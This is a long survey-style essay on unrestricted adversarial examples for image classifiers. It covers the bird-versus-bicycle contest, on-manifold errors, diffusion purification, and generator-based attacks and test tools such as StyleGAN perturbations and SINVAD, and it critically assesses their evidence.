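In September 2018, researchers at Google Brain and OpenAI announced a contest in which attackers could submit any image. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) set out the rules. Defenders would submit classifiers that tell birds from bicycles. Attackers would look for an image of a bird that a classifier confidently labels as a bicycle, or the reverse, and people would decide what each image showed.

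### Why the organisers dropped the distance limit

Most earlier work let attackers make only small changes to labelled images. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, object that real attackers often face no such limit. Two months earlier, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had asked whether bad actors might use adversarial examples against deployed systems at all. Brown and colleagues add that a network trained to resist small pixel changes may still fail on a slightly rotated picture, and that an attacker can try plausible images until the network misclassifies one.

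They also estimate how few images a distance limit covers. An image of 229 × 229 pixels with 256 possible values each can take $256^{229^2}$ forms. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 16, there are about 32 options per pixel, so the neighbourhoods of 40,152 ImageNet test images cover at most this fraction of all images:

$$\frac{40152 \times 32^{229^2}}{256^{229^2}}$$

Brown and colleagues give the result as about 1 in $10^{4494}$, but their formula gives about 1 in $10^{47354}$. Both numbers are vanishingly small, but the argument is weaker than it looks because nearly all possible images are visual static. The relevant figure is the share of recognisable birds and bicycles that lie near a test image, and nobody knows how to count those.

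### Birds, bicycles and unanimous labellers

Unlike an ordinary classifier, a defence could abstain instead of answering "bird" or "bicycle". A single confident mistake broke it, meaning that it answered "bird" for an image that every human labeller had called a bicycle, or the reverse. To keep defences from always abstaining, the organisers required each one to label at least 80% of a private set of clean images correctly, but it could abstain on any of the attackers' images. A defence could therefore win by detecting unusual images and abstaining on them.

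Attackers would receive the defence's code and trained weights. They could take photographs, render 3D scenes, edit images or use a generator, so the rules would have allowed Song and colleagues' attack. Half of the prize pool would go to the first defence to survive 90 days, and the other half to successful attackers. The organisers had not yet set the size of the pool.

At least three people would label each image. They had to answer "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other, and both answers included a statement that they were confident no other labeller would disagree. The bird or bicycle also had to fill at least half the image, with no part cut off or hidden. Toys and drawings did not count, but photorealistic renderings did.

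This rule was an early answer to the validity problem. People label the final image, so nobody has to assume that the seed's label still applies. An image that has changed class or become unrecognisable therefore never counts against the classifier.

However, the rule discards many real failures. If each of three labellers independently has a 90% chance of being certain about a fairly clear image, all three will be certain only 73% of the time. The five workers who labelled Song and colleagues' images were unanimous on only about half of them, so a unanimity rule would have thrown out many images that a majority accepted. The contest also excluded half-hidden and distant birds, which would be very common in ordinary use.

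Human labelling is also too slow to guide a search. One search by Zhao and colleagues could generate 800,000 images, whereas the contest allowed each team ten submissions a day. In practice, an automatic score has to guide the search, and people can check only the final results.

### The warm-up and the missing second phase

Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. SPSA, which estimates gradients from the classifier's output scores, made small pixel changes to 1,000 images. A grid search over rotations and shifts produced another 1,000. The last 100 came from the boundary attack, which uses only the predicted label and moves along the border between classes to find a smaller change to the image.

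The results are on the introductory page of the organisers' code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*. Each classifier could abstain on 20% of the images, and the percentages are its accuracy on the rest.

| Classifier | Submitted | Clean images | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google baseline, trained on ImageNet | Sept 2018 | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
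| Google baseline, trained on birds and bicycles | Oct 2018 | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| TRADESv2 | Jan 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | Dec 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

TRADESv2 is named after a training method introduced by Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. The method adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss whenever a small change to an image alters the network's output. *Unrestricted Adversarial Challenge*, the documentation for the entry with the perfect score, describes an ImageNet network trained with a "local linearity regularizer" and then adversarially trained on the contest's images.

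A perfect score against fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defence is robust. Brown and colleagues showed this themselves with a trivial defence that adds random noise to the image and rounds the output scores to 0 or 1. The noise keeps moving the decision boundary that the boundary attack tries to follow, and the rounding removes the gradual changes in score that SPSA needs. The defence stopped both attacks completely, although the network itself was no better than before.

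According to the organisers' page, they were checking the last entry and preparing to launch the full contest. There seems to be no public record of a launch, a winner or a cancellation. The repository's listing on Good First Issue, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, dates the last code change to 17 September 2020. The contest described in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) was a separate event. It is therefore unknown whether any classifier could have survived 90 days of open attack.

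### The argument that on-manifold mistakes are ordinary errors

The contest treated confident mistakes as something an opponent provokes. Stutz and colleagues, whose experiments with computer-drawn letters had a known correct label, argued that one kind of adversarial example is an ordinary mistake. Stutz and colleagues start from an image $x$ with label $y$ and alter it to get another image $\tilde{x}$ on the data manifold. They call $\tilde{x}$ an on-manifold adversarial example if

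$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad \text{but} \quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \;\text{ for all } y' \neq y$$

where $p$ is the true distribution of images and labels. The second condition means that $y$ is still the most likely correct label.

The argument assumes that the images of the task lie on a manifold, that the altered image $\tilde{x}$ is on it and so could occur in real data, and that its correct label is still $y$. A classifier's test error estimates how often it is wrong on images drawn from $p$. Since $p$ could produce $\tilde{x}$, a large enough test set would eventually contain the classifier's mistake on it, and the attack only finds that mistake sooner.

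Stutz and colleagues trained five networks on each of several training-set sizes, from 250 to 40,000 images, and attacked 2,500 test images, changing each latent number by at most 0.3. The attack succeeded less often as test error fell. This relationship was looser on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, where the learned generators were less accurate.

They concluded that pixel attacks leave the manifold almost at right angles after searching for the image nearest to each attacked image that their drawing program could produce with the same letter and font. The nearest image was almost always the original test image. They argue that if training has made the loss nearly constant along the manifold, then the gradient, which gives the direction of fastest increase, must be at a right angle to it. This can be only approximately true, because a loss that was exactly constant along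 the manifold would leave no on-manifold mistakes to find.

### Objections to the argument

The argument shows what kind of mistake $\tilde{x}$ is, but not how common such mistakes are. Test error is an average over the images that people produce, while an attack searches for the worst image near each starting point. A classifier could have a test error of 0.1% and still misclassify some image near every digit. The link between test error and the attack success rate is therefore an empirical finding, made mostly with small networks and small images.

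*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) gives a reason not to equate the mistakes found by latent-space attacks with ordinary test errors. It used a task whose correct label can be recomputed after the attack. Ordinary test errors tended to lie near the true boundary between classes, where a mistake is more excusable. The attack's mistakes on a standard network lay about as far from the boundary as typical images did. They resembled ordinary test errors only when the network had been trained with pixel noise. In another comparison, they fell between ordinary errors and typical images. A search can apparently find mistakes that random test images would rarely reveal, which makes it useful for testing.

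The premises are also hard to satisfy outside a synthetic dataset. Stutz and colleagues say that most of their on-manifold faces from CelebA were not very realistic. The argument does not apply to faces that could not occur in real data.

Zhang and colleagues challenge a further conclusion that Stutz and colleagues drew, that robustness and accuracy need not conflict. They split the robust error, the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified with a change of at most $\epsilon$, into two parts:

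$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the ordinary error and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs that are correctly classified but lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary. In the paper's example, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between consecutive intervals of length $\epsilon$. A perfect classifier has an ordinary error of 0% and a robust error of 100%, while a classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% for both.

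But in this example, the small change also changes the correct label, so the perfect classifier is right to change its answer. Stutz and colleagues had made the same objection to an earlier theoretical example.

The measurements by Zhang and colleagues are harder to dismiss. On CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to changes of 0.031 per pixel, raising the weight of their penalty from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 91.3% to 81.7%. This is consistent with the narrower claim by Stutz and colleagues that, for a given network and training method, improving accuracy with more data does not reduce robustness. They also found that adversarial training needs roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of normal training.

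### What attackers and testers have in common

When the premises hold, attackers and testers are looking for the same images and can use the same search. An attacker's success rate then roughly indicates a classifier's general quality, and the natural fix is to train on more or harder images. Brown and colleagues similarly wanted a guarantee that would cover accidents as well as attacks.

An attacker may need only one misclassified image, however unlikely it is to occur by chance, but a tester with a limited budget wants to know which mistakes users will encounter. Knowing that an image lies on the manifold is not enough to determine this.

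### Training on latent-space attacks

The training that Stutz and colleagues used to repair on-manifold mistakes minimises

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} \mathcal{L}\big(f(\text{dec}(z_n + \zeta)),\, y_n\big)$$

For each training image, encoded as $z_n$, the inner step finds the latent change $\zeta$, within a small limit $\eta$, that causes the highest loss. The outer step then trains the classifier to label the resulting decoded image as $y_n$.

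The benefit depended on the generator. Accuracy improved most on the font letters with few training images, but the gain largely disappeared on Fashion-MNIST. It returned when Stutz and colleagues replaced the generator with worst-case shifts, rotations and other simple transformations. Known transformations are therefore safer than a poor generator, although they cover far fewer kinds of change.

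Models trained this way still need protection against pixel changes. Stutz and colleagues combined this training with ordinary adversarial training, which improved accuracy but reduced robustness.

### Learned and perceptual limits on change

Other defences keep a limit around each image but measure change differently. Wong and Kolter, in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020), learn the set of allowed changes from examples. They use a conditional VAE, whose decoder $g$ takes an image $x$ and a latent vector $u$ and produces an altered version of $x$. The allowed versions are

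$$S(x) = \{g(u, x) : \|u\| \le \epsilon\}$$

If the examples are photographs of the same scene in different light, changing $u$ changes the lighting. A defender can train a classifier against the worst image in $S(x)$, or try to certify that no image in the set changes the prediction. Wong and Kolter apply this to lighting and to common image corruptions. The example pairs give a reason to trust the label, since they show the same thing before and after the change. But the protection covers only the kinds of change that someone has collected examples of, and only as far as the VAE reproduces them faithfully.

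In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Laidlaw and colleagues use LPIPS, which measures the distance between two images by comparing a neural network's internal responses to them rather than their pixels. They train classifiers against the worst changes within a limit on this distance, aiming to resist kinds of attack not used in training. They argue that the changes within this limit closely approximate the set of changes people cannot see.

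That set is still much smaller than the set of unrestricted adversarial examples. A newly generated image of a 5 has no original from which to measure a distance, and an image of a bird can be visibly changed and still show a bird. Widening the limit to allow such changes brings back the old labelling problem.

### Purification with a diffusion model

A purifier leaves the classifier alone and cleans its input. Some earlier purifiers, such as Defense-GAN, used GANs. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model. It first mixes the image $x$ with random noise $\varepsilon$,

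$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\alpha$ is smaller for larger amounts of noise, and then runs the diffusion model in reverse to recover a clean image for the classifier. The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's changes. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) describes the difficulty in choosing the amount: too little leaves the attack in place, and too much removes the content that determines the label.

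*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that DiffPure originally kept 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but that a later evaluation found such gains overestimated. There was good reason to expect this, because Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had already defeated thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They used attacks designed for each defence, and succeeded even though the defences' developers had tried such attacks themselves.

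Diffusion purifiers are particularly hard to test because the attacker needs the gradient through many denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory, and the random noise changes the result on every run. *DiffAttack* (2023) gives these obstacles as the reason earlier attacks failed. One shortcut, BPDA, runs the purifier normally but computes the gradient as if the purifier left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that this works against simple filters but much less well against diffusion models, which substantially alter even clean images. Nie and colleagues had instead used the adjoint method, which can also overstate accuracy under attack, according to *NADD* (2026).

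*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how much the choice of attack matters. One attack on a diffusion purifier left accuracy at 69% because it did not produce useful gradients. A second attack, which computed the gradient through the entire defence, started from 64 correctly classified images and left an average of 28.1% correct, or about 19.9% after allowing for the classifier's ordinary mistakes. The second attack took two days on two high-end graphics processors, so an evaluation with less computing power could easily have made the defence look strong.

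Evaluations from 2026 had similar results. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) reduces the memory needed to compute exact gradients and describes purifiers as particularly vulnerable to attackers who have those gradients. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on images of web-shop pages. Running the attack for longer on 20 pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by a further 15 percentage points and another's by 2.5. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to half its full range, the two purifiers still had 30% and 35% accuracy on ten pages. Changes that large can turn a whole picture grey, so the attack may still have missed some failures.

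All of these figures are for limited pixel changes, which purifiers are designed to remove. An unrestricted adversarial example from a good generator already resembles real data and may contain no noise to remove. If it is a 5 with an unusually round belly, a successful purifier should return the same 5, and the classifier will probably still label it a 6. A purifier that adds strong noise might make the digit's shape more typical, but it might also turn it into a different digit.

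## Changing chosen features inside the generator, 2019–2021

Song and colleagues changed only the latent vector at the generator's input, where a small change can alter an object's shape, position and colour at once. From 2019, two groups made changes further inside the generator, so they could choose between coarse and fine changes. One group, from Cornell University and Facebook, used a generator designed for this kind of control. The other, from the University of Oxford, developed a method that works with almost any generator, and presented it first as an attack and later as a way to test classifiers.

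### How StyleGAN separates coarse properties from fine detail

Older GANs feed the latent vector into the first layer only. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced StyleGAN, in which the vector influences every layer directly. An eight-layer mapping network turns the latent vector $z$ into an intermediate code $w$. For each layer of the network that generates the image, a learned transformation turns $w$ into a style, which is a scale $a_i$ and a shift $b_i$ for every channel $i$. A channel is a grid of numbers that records where a learned feature appears in the image.

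The drawing network starts from the same learned array for every image, so all the variety comes from the styles and from added noise. After each convolution, the style acts on each channel $h_i$ through an operation called adaptive instance normalisation:

$$\text{AdaIN}(h_i) = a_i\,\frac{h_i - \mu(h_i)}{\sigma(h_i)} + b_i$$

Subtracting the channel's mean $\mu$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma$ removes the channel's overall level and contrast, and the style then sets new ones. The next layer standardises its channels again, so much of each style's effect is limited to the layer where it is applied.

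There are 18 layers, two for each resolution from 4 × 4 to 1024 × 1024. On a 4 × 4 grid, each number influences a large part of the picture, so the early layers set coarse properties such as pose. The later layers work on finer grids and set details such as texture. *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms, in which the first layers control the camera's viewpoint, the middle layers control the furniture, and the last layers control the colours and materials.

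A style applies to a whole channel, so changing it affects the entire image. StyleGAN also adds separate random noise at each pixel, which produces small details. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) gives freckles as an example.

Normally all the styles come from the same $w$, but a user can change the code for one layer without changing the others. *Generative AI in Industrial Machine Vision* (2024) calls the larger space of layer-by-layer codes the extended intermediate latent space, $\mathcal{W}^+$. The test generator Mimicry later used the same layer structure.

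### The fine-grained attack

Poursaeed and colleagues start from a random StyleGAN image and change its styles $s$, its noise $\eta$, or both. Let $f$ be the classifier, $g$ the drawing network, and $J$ a loss that is low when the classifier favours class $t$. Each step changes the styles by

$$s \leftarrow s - \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_s\, J(f(g(s,\eta)),\, t)\big)$$

and a similar step changes the noise. In a targeted attack, $t$ is the wrong class that the attacker wants. In an untargeted attack, it is the class that the classifier considers least likely, which worked better than simply raising the loss of the original prediction. The search stops as soon as the classifier is fooled.

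The attack doesn't limit how much the image can change, but the searches are short. On LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes and objects, an untargeted attack took an average of 6.8 steps when it changed styles and 3.7 when it changed noise. Poursaeed and colleagues used a step size of 0.004 for styles, so ten steps can change each style value by at most 0.04.

The attacker also chooses which layers to change. Poursaeed and colleagues show separate results for the first six, middle six and last six of the 18 layers. Changes to the noise are barely visible, while changes to the styles can alter colours and poses and even add or remove objects.

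They attacked LSUN image classifiers and a classifier that sorted celebrity faces into male and female. To attack a real photograph, they first searched for styles and noise that reproduced it closely. They also attacked a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. For this they changed the scales and shifts inside another generator, which draws a picture from a map of labelled regions. After ten steps, the network labelled 2.7% of pixels correctly, compared with 67.9% on clean images. In a further experiment, they attacked an object detector.

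### People's labels and better accuracy on clean images

StyleGAN takes no class label as input, so the expected label has to be the category of images the generator was trained on, such as bedrooms. To check these labels, Poursaeed and colleagues showed each of 4,800 adversarial LSUN images to three workers on Mechanical Turk. The majority vote matched the expected label for 99.7% of the images with altered noise and 98.7% of those with altered styles.

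These rates are much higher than the 84% to 91% that Song and colleagues measured on three other datasets. The short searches probably helped, and so did the task, since a bedroom has to change a lot before people see it as another kind of scene. When asked whether images were real or generated, workers called 70.8% of the style-based images real, compared with 74.7% of unaltered StyleGAN images.

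The study did not include faces, where the labels are more doubtful. Poursaeed and colleagues noticed that the attack sometimes made women's faces more masculine or removed men's beards. A generated face belongs to no real person, so its appearance is the only basis for a label. If the search changes the features people use to label the face, the classifier's new answer may be reasonable.

Poursaeed and colleagues then added adversarial images to the training data, using only images that had fooled the network within ten steps, to avoid unrealistic ones. Accuracy rose on clean images as well as on adversarial ones:

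| Task | Clean images, before | Clean images, after | Adversarial images, before | Adversarial images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN classification | 88.9% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% |
| Face classification | 95.7% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| Segmentation | 67.9% | 69.3% | 2.7% | 60.2% |

Training on pixel perturbations usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Poursaeed and colleagues say that training on their own images has a different effect because those images stay on the manifold of realistic images. When they trained classifiers on images from Song and colleagues' attack, accuracy on clean images fell by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points on MNIST, SVHN and CelebA.

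Wrong labels are another plausible explanation for that fall. People had rejected a much larger share of Song and colleagues' images than of the LSUN images, and Stutz and colleagues' classifier had also become slightly worse when the search could cross into other classes.

The gains on clean images are small, between 0.5 and 1.4 points. The comparison includes no network trained on ordinary StyleGAN images, so some of the improvement may come from having more training images rather than from choosing images that the classifier gets wrong.

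Poursaeed and colleagues also report breaking a certified defence on ImageNet, reducing its accuracy from 63.1% on clean images to 21.7% on style-based ones. As with Song and colleagues' attack, this result does not contradict the defence's certificates.

### Retraining the generator to attack

The Oxford group's first method, described by Dunn, Pouget and colleagues in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019), changed the weights of a class-conditional GAN until most of the images it generated fooled a particular classifier. It did not search for individual images. The training rewarded the generator both for realistic images and for misclassified ones, but these goals conflicted so strongly that their gradients came to point in nearly opposite directions. Dunn and colleagues therefore started with a fully trained GAN and included the reward for misclassification in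 only some training steps.

They attacked Kolter and Wong's certified MNIST network, which Song and colleagues had also attacked. People saw the requested digit in 80% of the images that fooled the network. Sampling the original GAN produced misclassified images much less often, and people saw the requested digit in only 66% of them. About a third of those apparent mistakes therefore arose because the generator failed to draw the requested digit.

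After the retraining, each new image takes one pass through the generator, whereas Song and colleagues' method runs a new search for each image. The attack could also adapt to a defence. Dunn and colleagues repeatedly trained a classifier on 80,000 of the generated images and then retrained the generator against it, and after 30 rounds the generator could still learn to fool the classifier. However, the attack reduced image quality, and on ImageNet a standard score for generated images typically fell from 70 to 12.

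### Perturbing activations

In January 2020, the group left the generator's weights alone and changed its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Dunn, Melham and Kroening (2020), in *Semantic Adversarial Perturbations using Learnt Representations*, write the generator as a sequence of layers $g_1, \dots, g_n$ and add a perturbation $p_i$ to the output of each:

$$h_i = g_i(h_{i-1}) + p_i, \qquad h_0 = z$$

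The last output, $h_n$, is the image. If every $p_i$ is zero, this is the ordinary generated image, which serves as the seed. The search is for perturbations, at one layer or at all of them, that change the classifier's prediction.

Any attack that works on a classifier's input pixels can also perform this search. If the attacker perturbs only layer 3, for example, the generator's later layers, followed by the classifier, form a single network that takes layer 3's activations as input and returns a class. The attack then perturbs these activations instead of pixels.

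The method also works with generators that are not style-based. For ImageNet, Dunn and colleagues used BigGAN, a class-conditional GAN. Changing activations near its input affected the shape, size and position of whole objects, changes in the middle affected smaller features, and changes near the output looked like ordinary pixel noise. Activations also have a position in the image, so perturbing them can alter just one region, such as part of a dog's ear, whereas changing a single StyleGAN style cannot.

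### Scaling the changes

Neurons' activations have different ranges, so a change of 0.1 might be trivial for one neuron and large for another. Dunn and colleagues ran the generator 256 times, recorded each neuron's lowest and highest value, and scaled its perturbation to that range. They then judged by eye the largest perturbation at each layer that still left images recognisable, and weighted the layers so that these perturbations counted as equally large.

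This makes the changes comparable, but a large enough perturbation can still push a neuron's activation beyond any value it had in normal use. On MNIST, some altered digits turned into meaningless blobs, and Dunn and colleagues suspect that the later layers had received activations unlike any they had learned to handle. As a precaution, they added perturbations before each ReLU rather than after it, so that the next layer still receives no negative values.

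The October 2020 revision, *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, describes a search that gradually relaxes a limit on the total size of the perturbation, so that it tries small changes before larger ones. On MNIST, the limit starts at 0.1 and grows by 0.001 after each gradient step.

### What people saw

In the January experiments, MNIST digits easily changed class when the perturbation was applied early in the generator. Dunn and colleagues called this "class smudging" and avoided much of it by training a generator only on nines. Against Kolter and Wong's network, between 77% and 84% of untargeted attacks inside the generator produced a misclassified image that people still labelled as a nine. For targeted attacks, which had to produce a particular wrong answer, the rate was 61% to 73%. Spreading the perturbation over all layers raised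 the targeted rate to 74%, probably because each layer needed only a small change.

For the October version, people also checked ImageNet images made against four classifiers. They first judged whether the unaltered image showed the requested class, then whether the altered one still did. The answers included "It is unclear what this image shows".

In the first check, people rejected 28% of the unaltered images overall, and between 24% and 42% for each of the 16 combinations of classifier and layer group. The classifier had already given all these images the requested label, so agreement between the generator and the classifier was poor evidence of what people would see.

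Two of the classifiers were adversarially trained against pixel changes. On ImageNet, this training considerably reduced robustness to coarse changes inside the generator. On MNIST, it helped against changes in the last four layers of the generator but made almost no difference against changes in the first four. Robustness to pixel perturbations is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier handles changes in shape or position.

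### Looking for faults that testers had planted

In July 2021, the Oxford group presented the method at ISSTA, a software testing conference. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* shared one of its sessions with DeepHyperion, a tool that searches hand-built input models. The version of the method in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* perturbs only the first six of BigGAN's 18 layers, because these control the features that people can most easily name. Starting with all perturbations at zero, it follows the gradient to reduce

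$$L(p) = \max_{y \neq t} f_y(x) - f_t(x) + c$$

where $x$ is the altered image, $f_y(x)$ is the classifier's score for class $y$, and $t$ is the chosen wrong class. The search succeeds when $L(p)$ falls below zero, which means that the score of $t$ exceeds every other score by more than $c$. One test took 0.8 minutes on average.

For their main experiment, Dunn and colleagues gave classifiers known faults by training them on small, deliberately biased datasets, so that each would distinguish two classes by an irrelevant feature. For example, one network learned to call a building a palace under a clear sky and a castle under a cloudy one. The researchers generated 100 tests in each direction and counted how many showed the irrelevant feature changing as expected from the fault.

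| Planted fault | First class to second | Second class to first |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow, husky on grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace under clear sky, castle under cloudy sky | 67% | 73% |
| Screen switched on, monitor switched off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver sloping down, ballpoint pen sloping up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug with handle on right, cup with handle on left | 15% | 16% |
| Alp in strong colours, volcano in weak colours | 94% | 88% |
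| German shepherd with tongue in, golden retriever with tongue out | 25% | 34% |
| Orange with leaves, lemon without leaves | 69% | 11% |

The planted fault appeared in some tests for every network, which is impressive because the search had no information about it. The low rates may come partly from the generator, which could easily remove leaves from around an orange but rarely produced lemons with leaves.

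The researchers judged the images themselves, knowing which change to look for, and acknowledge that this was subjective. They also report no corresponding counts for networks without the faults, and the percentages would be more convincing with that baseline. If castles appear under cloudy skies more often than palaces do in BigGAN's training data, making a palace more like a castle might darken the sky whichever classifier is being tested.

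Dunn and colleagues put the rate for existing methods at 0%, because tiny pixel changes cannot turn snow into grass. But they had already confirmed each fault with a few photographs with the bias reversed. A tester who already suspects that the sky is the cause can therefore find the fault with ordinary photographs, so the generator is more useful when the tester doesn't know what to suspect.

### Faults in an ordinary classifier

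Dunn and colleagues next tested EfficientNet-B4, then among the most accurate ImageNet classifiers, without planting any fault in it. They generated at least 200 failing tests for each pair of classes. They found no simple rules like the one about the sky in these tests, and they attribute this to networks relying on features that people have no words for.

To show that pixel-based testing would miss these faults, they measured how far 1,000 altered images lay from their seeds. Every image was beyond the usual pixel limits. They then gave the tests to two versions of ResNet50, another classifier, that had adversarial training against pixel changes:

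| Tests made for | Accuracy on pixel-based tests | Accuracy on generator-based tests |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 56% and 53% | 27% and 24% |
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 36% and 32% | 25% and 22% |

The robust networks coped much better with pixel-based tests, so Dunn and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of test find different faults.

Changed labels could account for part of the difference. This experiment included no new human check, and Dunn and colleagues rely on their earlier finding that about 80% of altered images keep the seed's label. If a fifth of the generated tests had changed class and the robust networks never gave those the seed's label, an accuracy of 36% for ResNet50 would fall to 29%, close to the measured 25%, so that result is weak evidence. For EfficientNet-B4, an accuracy of 56% would fall only to 45%, still far above the measured 27%, so that result is harder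 to explain this way.

The 80% also applies only to images whose seeds people had accepted. If people accept 72% of seeds, as in the October experiments, and 80% of the images made from those seeds keep their label, then about 58% of tests both start from an accepted seed and keep its label. The rate was lower on digits, where Riccio and Tonella later found that 54% of the method's valid MNIST images kept their labels.

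### From attack to test

| Version | What changes | Name for a result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | The generator's weights | Unrestricted adversarial input |
| January 2020 | Activations at one layer or all layers | Semantic adversarial example |
| October 2020 | Activations, compared by group of layers | Context-sensitive feature perturbation |
| July 2021 | Activations in the first six layers | Failing test |

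The largest technical change came in January 2020, while the group was still writing about attacks. Much of what changed later was the vocabulary. A failing test in the ISSTA version is essentially Song and colleagues' unrestricted adversarial example, and the limit on perturbation size became a "similarity constraint".

The new vocabulary made an assumption explicit by defining a similarity constraint as one that guarantees the altered image keeps the seed's label. A limit that preserves the label about 80% of the time does not meet that definition. In practice, the search did not even enforce the limit. Dunn and colleagues found that the perturbation was usually still acceptably small when the prediction changed.

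The experiments changed more than the method. In the earlier papers, a success was an image that fooled the classifier but kept its true label. The experiments with planted faults instead looked for pairs of images that let a person see why the classifier had changed its answer. These images don't have to be realistic. If a classifier recognises an odd-looking palace but then calls it a castle because clouds were added, it is relying on the wrong feature.

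## Test generators built on variational autoencoders, 2020–2024

In 2020, two groups of software engineers began generating test images with variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE's encoder lets a search start from any existing image without a separate inverter, but the generated images are often blurred.

### SINVAD

Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, searched the latent space with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and breeds new ones from the best. Let $E$ be the encoder, $D$ the decoder, $f$ the classifier under test and $x_0$ a seed from the test set. The tool works as follows:

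1. Encode the seed as $E(x_0)$.
2. Form a population by adding different standard normal noise to $E(x_0)$ for each member.
3. Decode each latent vector with $D$ and classify the image.
4. Score each image with a fitness function, where lower is better.
5. Select the vectors with the best scores. Make new ones by joining the first part of one vector to the rest of another (crossover) and adding a little noise (mutation).
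6. Return to step 3 with the new population.

The main fitness function is

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if } f(x) = f(x_0) \\ \|E(x) - E(x_0)\| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

SINVAD gives the worst possible score to any image that leaves the classifier's prediction unchanged, and ranks the others by how close they are to the seed. This objective is almost the same as Zhao and colleagues'. In effect, SINVAD takes the classifier's prediction for the seed as the expected output for every image derived from that seed.

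All images whose predictions are unchanged score equally badly, so the search has no guidance until the noise in step 2 moves some member of the population into another class. The MNIST VAE has latent vectors of 400 numbers, so the noise has a length of about 20, the same as a typical latent vector under the standard normal distribution. The search therefore starts far from the seed and works inwards. In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026), SINVAD changed the prediction for only 29% to 44% of seeds, depending on the classifier, when allowed 10,000 images per seed.

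Changing the fitness function changes what the tool looks for. One version gives an infinite score to every image that the classifier doesn't assign to a chosen target class. Another looks for images on which two classifiers disagree. A third uses surprise, a measure of how unusual an image is for a classifier, which compares the neurons' outputs for that image with their outputs for the training images. If $\text{LSA}(x)$ is the surprise of image $x$ and $t$ is the level the tester wants, the fitness is

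$$F(x) = |\text{LSA}(x) - t|$$

For this version, Kang and colleagues used hill climbing, a simpler search that adds random noise to each latent number in turn and keeps the change if the fitness improves.

Kang and colleagues ran the same search on raw pixels for comparison. Both searches reached similar fitness, but the pixel search produced something like static, while the latent search produced a recognisable digit. The starting points favoured the VAE, since a random latent vector already decodes to something like a digit and random pixels don't. A later experiment removed this advantage by starting the pixel search from real test images, and the results looked like digits covered in noise. The researchers judged all these images by eye.

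### Images that confuse people too

The journal version, *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024), added a large human study. For each of 100 MNIST digits and 100 handwritten letters from EMNIST, the researchers used SINVAD to find an image on the classifier's boundary between two classes. They then made two more images on the same boundary with pixel attacks, the fast gradient sign method and the Carlini–Wagner attack. About 300 people per dataset rated how much each image resembled each of the two classes, on a scale from 1 to 5. The confusion score is

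$$5 - |\text{target rating} - \text{source rating}|$$

where the source is the seed's class and the target is the other one. A clear 7, rated 5 as a 7 and 1 as a 9, scores 1. An image rated 3 for both scores 5.

SINVAD produced the most confusing of the four images, counting the unaltered seed, for 55% of the MNIST seeds and 58% of the EMNIST seeds. People took slightly longer over SINVAD's images, averaging 7.2 seconds on MNIST compared with 6.1 for real digits. On EMNIST, they took longer over SINVAD's images than over those from the fast gradient sign method, but the difference could be due to chance. Static would also score as confusing because it resembles neither class, so Kang and colleagues checked for meaningless images by adding the two class ratings together. The sum on MNIST averaged 6.12 for SINVAD and 6.24 for real digits, so SINVAD's images were not meaningless.

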